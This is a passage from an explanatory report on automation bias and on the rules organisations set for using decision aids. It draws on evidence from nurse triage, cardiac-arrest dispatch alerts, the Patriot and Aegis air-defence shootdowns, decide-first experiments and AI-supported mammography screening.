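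A larger study by O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (2007), linked the opinions of nurses at Scotland's NHS 24 to their calls. Of 263 nurses, 62% disagreed that it is best to avoid overriding the algorithms unless absolutely necessary. In 231,112 calls taken by 211 of these nurses, 16% of callers were advised to look after themselves. The tenth of nurses who gave this advice most often did so at three times the rate of the tenth who gave it least often. The service assigned calls to nurses in sequence, so differences between callers probably explain little of this variation.

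Compared with nurses who strongly agreed with avoiding overrides, those who disagreed had about 1.5 times the odds of advising self-care. But only four nurses strongly agreed, and attitudes to risk in general did not convincingly explain the variation. The study did not follow up the patients, so it cannot show whether the nurses who most often advised self-care were the better judges.

### A mandate for beginners only

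When staff can choose whether to use the aid, those with more experience tend to use it less. *Implementing telephone triage in general practice* found that, in a trial of phone triage by nurses, some nurses new to triage found the software useful for training, while more experienced ones did not use it or ignored its suggestions. *Variations in contact patterns and dispatch guideline adherence* found that operators at Norway's emergency centres reported using the national dispatch guideline in more than 75% of emergency calls on average, but those who also worked on ambulances used it less.

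Storhaug, Mead and Steinsbekk (2017), in *A qualitative study of employees’ opinions on establishing a generic call-centre*, interviewed 14 staff and managers in central Norway whose services were about to merge. Seven worked for an out-of-hours doctors' service and seven for a service that answers alarm bracelets worn by people living alone. The merged centre was to take all unplanned health calls, and its planners expected staff to resolve 80% of them by phone using standard decision software.

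The staff disagreed about whether the software should be mandatory. Some at the doctors' service thought a mandate would stop them from drawing on their experience or consulting a doctor. They wanted the software as a supplement, but suggested it could be mandatory for inexperienced operators. Others wanted it mandatory for everyone, and one said that staff are not there "to base advice on one's own opinions".

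Both sides expected more patients to need an appointment under a mandate, because many callers exaggerate their symptoms. Some thought this would defeat the purpose of the new centre. Others saw over-triage as quality assurance, since a doctor would see any patient whose case was in doubt. The interviews by Storhaug and colleagues explain why staff disagreed, but they cannot show which view was right because staff had not yet used the system.

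Requiring beginners to follow the software makes sense where they know too little to improve on its advice. NHS 111 has a version of this rule, based on clinical training instead of time in the job. But beginners may also be the least able to notice a wrong result, as the inexperienced radiologists were in the mammography experiment. A centre could reduce this risk by making it easy to pass a doubtful call to a clinician. It could also use audits to decide when someone may override the software, since auditors already judge who is safe to work with less supervision.

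### An optional alert for cardiac arrest

Copenhagen's dispatchers have more training and more freedom than most handlers at NHS 111. About 70% are nurses and the rest are paramedics, and they receive six weeks of training for the role. According to *Why and when citizens call for emergency help*, they usually ask whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, follow a flowchart if there is no sign of cardiac arrest, and choose a category and priority. The software then suggests a response.

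Dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest quickly and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested an additional aid that transcribed the call and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the aid could show a prominent alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

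The software alone found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it raised many more false alarms. The comparison covers 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly not classed as arrests | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

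From September 2018 to December 2019, the researchers randomly assigned whether dispatchers saw the alert in 5,242 calls that the software had flagged as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers could ignore an alert without giving a reason, but if they heeded it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. The main analysis included 654 calls after the researchers removed false alerts and other calls, such as those in which someone had already started chest compressions.

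| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after a visible alert, and about 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared, so the alert seems to have had almost no effect on how quickly they recognised it. In 22 calls, they missed a real arrest that the software had flagged. This is underuse of automated advice, whereas the students in Skitka's flight task overused it.

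However, the alert had little room to improve recognition. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests without the alert, so even following every alert would have added only 9.5 points. The rate was this high because the trial left out the arrests that the software missed, which were probably hard for dispatchers too. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. Dispatchers may also have applied what they learned from the alerts to calls without one, which would hide some of the benefit.

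The dispatchers had reasons to give the alerts little weight. More than four in five of the alerts shown to them were false, which is enough to cause alert fatigue. The software also didn't explain its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, so a dispatcher who disagreed had nothing to check. Blomberg and colleagues later thought they should have trained the dispatchers more.

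A rule to act on every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests across both groups, and to recognise others about 20 seconds sooner. It would also have sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. That trade-off could be reasonable in a city with spare ambulances, but not in one where a needless dispatch delays help for someone else.

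A weaker mandate might bring some of the benefit with much smaller drawbacks. Call centres could require dispatchers to ask again, after every alert, whether the patient is breathing normally, then let them decide whether to send an ambulance. The question takes a few seconds and would make it slightly harder to ignore an alert. The Copenhagen trial did not test this, because it varied whether dispatchers saw the alert, not what they had to do about it.

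*Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (2026) describes a later feasibility study in Norway, which tested a broader aid with simulated calls. Trained callers rang operators with standardised problems before the operators had the prototype and again while they were using it. The researchers assessed triage accuracy, patient safety, communication and call length. Because the calls with the prototype came second, practice could explain part of any improvement. But researchers could use similar simulated calls to compare an optional aid with a mandatory one.

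## Operating doctrine in air defence

Some air-defence systems can launch a missile unless the crew stops them, whereas in Copenhagen nothing happened after a cardiac arrest alert unless a dispatcher acted on it. The US Army's Patriot, which fires from the ground at aircraft and missiles, and the US Navy's Aegis, which does the same from warships, can work either way. Commanders decide which arrangement a crew uses, so the choice is a workplace rule.

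### What the crew sees and who fires

The crew's screen shows each object the radar detects as a symbol called a track. The software can classify a track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer this signal automatically with a code. An object that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

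The system then picks out the threatening tracks. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two engagement modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. CSET lists equivalent settings for Aegis.

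The modes differ most when the crew is distracted, confused or too slow.

| If the crew does nothing | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| The track is an enemy missile | The missile may get through | The system fires at the missile |
| The track is a friendly aircraft | The aircraft is safe | The system fires at the aircraft |

A mode that requires the crew's authorisation gives the same result as a fully automatic mode if the crew authorises whatever the system recommends. Hawley writes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

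Which mode is safer depends on the number of enemy missiles relative to friendly flights. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a war with 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, it would produce about four false missile tracks, almost a third of the total. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one in 200 missile tracks would be false. Automatic mode could be reckless in the first war and sensible in the second, even though the software is equally accurate in both.

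The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot units engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. They also shot down two coalition aircraft, so two of the 11 American engagements that Hawley counts were mistakes.

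### How automatic mode became the default

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because it would be used only in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft and missiles are harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use automatic mode.

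The Army changed its view after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, and a miss can cause severe damage. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recounts how a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. A timing error in the software caused the failure, not a hesitant crew, but the deaths show why an army might fear failing to fire more than firing wrongly.

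Hawley warned in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble, but says he could not persuade the Army's system and training developers. CSET reports that by 2002 official Army guidance called automatic engagement the "default" mode. The Army had also cut crews' training and experience after the Gulf War, so crews were less prepared to supervise a system that now operated more independently.

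### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer, and the crew fired. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, and both people on board died.

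According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry's findings, the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The board considered those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified, and it identified several other causes.

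Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the Army had programmed it to recognise many kinds of these missiles from around the world, using criteria so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. A correct answer to Patriot's encrypted signal would have prevented the launch. Patriot could also send an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes for it loaded.

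The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that waiting would probably have helped even in that time, because the system would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to identify false alarms. A rule to wait as long as possible might have saved the Tornado, though it would have put the crew in greater danger if the track had been a real missile.

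Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the shootdown that killed the Tornado's crew, though other systems might have prevented it. This fits the inquiry's findings, but it also makes the shootdown weak evidence about any single rule. Narrower criteria, a working IFF, a data link or a short delay might each have prevented it.

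### An order that launched a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

About ten days later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

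The commanders had tried to make firing require an action to approve it again, but they used a switch that was not designed for this. Under the new procedure, changing a launcher's status meant both "get ready" and "you may fire". Someone who meant only to ready the launcher could therefore approve firing without knowing it, and a rule that requires consent does not protect people in that case.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

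In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile. The battery had not fired, and nobody died.

### Trust as an official policy

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory attributed the two shootdowns partly to automation bias among the crews. The term fits only loosely, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had little information that contradicted the system. The aircraft did not respond to IFF, and its flight path met the criteria for a missile. The crew might have learned more by waiting, but their training discouraged waiting.

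The nurse who drew blood after a sepsis alert did so despite doubting the alert, but nothing suggests that the Patriot crew doubted the track. An employer that teaches staff to trust a system, rather than just ordering them to comply with it, may remove the doubt that would lead them to check.

The official inquiries also support the central point, so it does not depend only on Hawley, who had predicted such accidents and may be inclined to see them as proof. The British board listed firing doctrine and training among the causes. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

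Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. Crews could test it only near the end of development, when major changes were too expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and information.

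Americans for Responsible Innovation's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a weapon is in use. The events of 2003 only partly support this, because commanders changed the firing procedure within days. But they had to work with Patriot's existing controls, and their improvised use of the launcher switch contributed to the second shootdown.

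### Patriot compared with Aegis

CSET uses the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to argue that organisations can run similar technology in very different ways. In its account, the Army favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured human ones. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training material also warns that IFF equipment may be faulty.

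The Navy's approach did not prevent a much deadlier mistake. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

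| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Aegis and Flight 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task at the time | Protecting ground troops from missiles | Responding to Iranian boats |
| Time to decide | About one minute | About four minutes |
| What the system showed | A missile, wrongly | A climbing aircraft, correctly |
| Link to other units | Radio through another battery | Shared tracks with another warship |
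| What the crew believed | The system's classification | That the aircraft was descending |
| Deaths | 2 | 290 |

CSET describes the Vincennes incident as a failure to trust correct information, and says that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding, summarising the official investigation, says only that Aegis supplied accurate data, including the altitude. Rejecting a correct identification would be underuse of the system's advice, but if the crew misread a column of numbers, they may never have received that advice.

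Ding gives several reasons why the crew might have misread the data. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. In the 1970s, an engineer had pressed the manufacturer to add this information. The crew may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude.

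In another reconstruction, the mistake arose from the way ships shared tracks. Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to a track number that USS Sides had entered, and reused the old number for a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft. If so, their mistake did not come from trusting the system too little or too much, and an automatic warning that the number had changed could have prevented it.

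These uncertainties, and the differences in mission and time, weaken the comparison between the two services. CSET's quotations about the Navy's caution come from a 1991 training manual, published three years after the airliner was shot down, so they may reflect lessons from that event. The passage about faulty IFF ends with an instruction that if time is short and no correct answer comes, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This default favours firing, even though a person applies it.

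The number of accidents cannot show which approach is safer. A fair comparison would require data on how often each system classified friendly or civilian aircraft as threats, and how often crews caught the error. But Vincennes shows that requiring a human decision can fail to prevent a wrong launch when the crew is under stress and the display is hard to read, because the rule does not give the crew the information they need to recognise the mistake.

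### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask, and wrote that it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that phase of the war, and no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned whether the rule would have prevented a necessary launch. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

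The Army also replaced the improvised standby procedure with a new control called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how it requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This gives the same protection as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks.

Training changed less. The Army added situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications, and Hawley says it came to accept that Patriot is not always right. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Hawley's team tested a course that replaced set drills with repeated practice on difficult cases. The results were positive, but the Army mostly adopted the equipment rather than the teaching method.

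Hawley reports no error rates from before and after these changes, but he says crews in later operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's director of testing concluded from one such test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The lack of further shootdowns in the 2003 war proves little, because the Air Force had taken away the crews' authority to fire.

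The British board's remedies put less of the burden on Patriot crews. Its reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. Such measures reduce the number of false tracks, so safety depends less on a crew questioning one within a minute.

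### Cadets, official assurances and international guidance

An experiment suggests that what an organisation tells people about a system can strongly affect how they use it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

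The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy. Cadets nevertheless changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they believed the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they did not. Responding to evidence of testing is reasonable, but it means an unjustified official assurance could lead people to accept more wrong advice.

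The cadets followed wrong advice less often than 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022. On easier images with wrong AI advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often. The cadets' advantage may be due to military education, the selection of cadets, or the three years between the surveys. All participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which Patriot crews do not do.

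Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are due to the organisation, not the operator's bias. They did not test a rule on using the aid, but they suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Such a study could give crews the same display and vary only whether they must order a launch or stop one.

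International guidance addresses automation bias in general terms. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. A May 2025 draft text from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. These provisions leave each military to decide when a crew must order a launch and when it need only be able to stop one.

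The US military has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term. He says that in practice it can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. A more useful requirement would state how long the crew has to decide, what information from outside the system it can check, and what happens if the crew does nothing.

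## Rules that limit or delay use of the aid

A decide-first rule requires the user to study the case and record a judgement before seeing the advice. A Patriot crew, by contrast, saw the system's classification of a track before forming its own view. Other rules ban the aid altogether or for part of the work, as when an airline has its pilots fly some approaches by hand.

### What a recorded first judgement protects against

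Many public bodies show officials the software's advice before they have judged the case themselves. In Catalonia's prisons, officials see a program's estimate of an inmate's risk of reoffending and then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials disagree with the program 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This procedure lets officials finish a case without forming their own opinion, though the low override rate does not prove that they fail to check the estimates.

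Advice that comes first can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. It also directs their attention, so a doctor who has just read "pneumonia" will look for signs of pneumonia. Under a decide-first rule, users examine the evidence before they see the advice, and if their answer differs from the aid's, they have a reason to look again. The rule should also reduce omission errors, because users have searched the whole case before learning what the aid flagged.

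*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the evidence against the advice, from a strong form, in which they see that evidence and follow the advice anyway. A decide-first rule, which requires people to record their own judgement before seeing the advice, directly addresses only the weak form, because someone who trusts the software more than their own judgement can record a correct answer and then abandon it.

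Users can also anchor on their own first answer. When people revise an estimate, they typically give advice a weight of only about 30%, which Rosbach and colleagues call advice discounting. A decide-first rule may therefore increase underuse of correct advice when the user's first judgement was wrong.

### Two early experiments

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified it 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting advice. They either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

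| Participants who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, without lowering overall accuracy. These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't isolate the effect of deciding first. When the AI was wrong, people using the designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

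*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the rule by itself with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the chest. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgement before seeing it. The difference came almost entirely from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 judgements. Those 70 were about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI had disagreed.

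This stubbornness had a drawback, because the AI was right more often than the radiologists (94% of findings against about 90%). On the findings where experts are most likely to agree, those who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, both gaps could be due to chance.

### Newer trials

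The clearest evidence for the rule comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to decide first, see the AI's advice first, or work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a teaching error that experts had judged plausible. One error was to infer from a pupil's silence in class that the pupil was not engaged, although the pupil took notes and finished the work.

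| | Decided first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and reason when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was wrong, people who decided before seeing it did about as well as those without AI. When it was right, both groups with AI did better than those without. The rule therefore removed most of the harm from bad advice and seemed to keep most of the benefit from good advice, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial loss of that benefit.

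Having people judge a case before they see the automated advice helps less if they then abandon a correct judgement. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with an AI that contradicted the testimony in the last of three cases. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But after the first group saw the AI's wrong answer, only 43.2% of their final verdicts were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group when they confirmed or changed the AI's answer. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright, but many of the others moved to a "medium" probability of guilt.

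An organisation that requires users to decide before reading the advice should record that first judgement. If it keeps only the final one, nobody can tell whether the user was right before reading the advice. When the first judgement and the advice disagree, the organisation could also send the case to a second person who has seen neither.

Physicians also abandon correct judgements after seeing wrong advice from an AI model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they used a model. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. A supporting citation made physicians much more likely to accept correct advice (77% with a citation, 34% without) but much less likely to resist wrong advice (35% with a citation, 92% without).

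Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion brought no clear gain in a trial where the AI was usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored almost nine percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

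In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the rule, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man and then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed both correct and incorrect advice less often than people who saw it from the start, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. When people could ask for the AI's answer, they followed it more often if they had requested it, so letting them ask did not make them more sceptical.

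Such measures may give some people little protection. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who least enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that their designs most helped people who enjoy such thinking.

### When deciding first is worth its costs

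A decide-first rule gains accuracy when the advice is wrong and may lose some when it is right. Let *G* be the gain, *L* the loss, and *q* the share of advice that is wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, the rule improves accuracy when

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

| | Trainee teachers | Veterinary radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when the advice is wrong (*G*) | 16.2 points | 4 points |
| Loss when the advice is right (*L*) | 1.0 point | 2 points |
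| Rule improves accuracy if the share of wrong advice exceeds | 6% | 33% |
| Share of wrong advice in the experiment | 50% | About 6% |

By this estimate, the rule suited the trainee teachers but not the radiologists. The thresholds are rough, especially for the radiologists, because their comparison uses only findings on which experts tend to agree. At the pessimistic end of Yan's margin of error, the loss would be about 12 points, and the rule would be worthwhile only if more than two-fifths of the advice were wrong. An organisation with a very accurate aid so needs good evidence that deciding first does little harm when the aid is right. It may still prefer the rule if following wrong advice is far more harmful than rejecting right advice.

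Requiring people to decide before seeing the advice seems to add little time, though even a minute may be too long for a dispatcher or a missile crew. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists spent about three minutes on each image whether or not they decided first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, deciding first added about a minute to cases that took over ten minutes. This difference was not statistically significant, but when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, it rose to about a minute and a half and became significant.

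Users may dislike the rule more than the time it adds would suggest. The radiologists who decided first rated the AI as less useful. In the meal experiment, people did worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the design more, so an employer that chooses the procedure staff prefer may pick the least protective one. Staff who dislike the rule could also enter a token first judgement to unlock the advice, as some doctors typed "CCCC" to get past a prescribing alert.

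With a chatbot, the user's first judgement can influence the software as well as the user. Everett and colleagues had doctors paste their own answers into the AI system and told it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% when the AI had. The AI's advice is of little use as a second opinion if it repeats the user's judgement, so the user should record that judgement where the AI cannot read it.

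Making the evidence easy to inspect might provide some of the same protection without a delay. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the AI's source documents in the same window, and most named the documents as their most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. The experiment did not compare access to the documents with a rule that people decide first. Participants also could not see where the documents came from, which a professional fact-checker would want to know.

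### Reading order in mammography

Breast screening has had a decide-first rule since the 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998, for use as a "second reader". The radiologist examined the images unaided, then switched on the program's marks and looked again at the marked areas. The program was meant only to add findings, so radiologists were not supposed to dismiss a suspicious area because the program hadn't marked it.

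The rule that radiologists finish their unaided reading before looking at the computer's marks did not make computer-aided detection programs useful. In a study published in 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 American mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection and 130,000 that they read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. The study was observational, and the researchers could not check whether radiologists followed the rule.

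Readers can also be reassured when a detection program leaves a mammogram unmarked. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues had 20 readers judge 60 sets of mammograms with the program's output and 19 others judge the same sets without it. They had chosen an unusually large share of cancers that the program got wrong. Readers with the output found fewer cancers than those without it, and the difference was largest for cancers the program had failed to mark correctly.

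In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw the advice from the start, and wrong advice almost halved the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility. No group decided before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of this drop the old order, in which radiologists decide first, would have prevented.

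Experience may protect against automation bias better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, had nine readers examine brain scans with and without AI. False AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal from 63.3% to 23.3%, but very experienced readers called 63.3% normal either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

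In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram and a further discussion settles disagreements. Newer AI systems can mark images, but they can also sort them so that only the riskier ones get two readers, or replace one of the readers.

Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. They could see the scores, as well as marks on the riskier images. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites the trial among evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44%. The final results, published in January 2026, also counted cancers that appeared between screenings.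 There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's criterion for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

A rule that two radiologists must read every image before any AI is involved would give up the saving in work, and perhaps the extra cancers found. A less strict decide-first rule could let the software determine how many people read an image but hide its marks until each reader has recorded a judgement. The trial did not vary when radiologists saw the marks, so nobody knows whether hiding them would have reduced the benefit.

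Independent judgement is easier to preserve when AI replaces one of two readers. In a Stockholm study of about 55,600 women, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The AI and the radiologists read the images separately, and their findings were combined only in the later discussion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes second readers who reviewed marks from the first reader, either a radiologist or an AI. This loses the independence that makes a second reading valuable.

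*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme that showed radiologists some AI results before they read a mammogram and others only afterwards. Radiologists could see in their worklist which mammograms the AI had tagged "normal" before opening them, and could read those one after another in a separate list. This saves time but makes omission errors more likely. The software also had a safety net, an alert that prompted radiologists to look again if they judged an image unsuspicious but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

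The visible tags also complicated the study's comparison. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, partly because switching made discussions with colleagues easier. The researchers had to change their analysis to allow for this. A screening programme that lets staff choose when to use the aid will have the same trouble measuring its effect.

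### Asiana 214 and flying by hand

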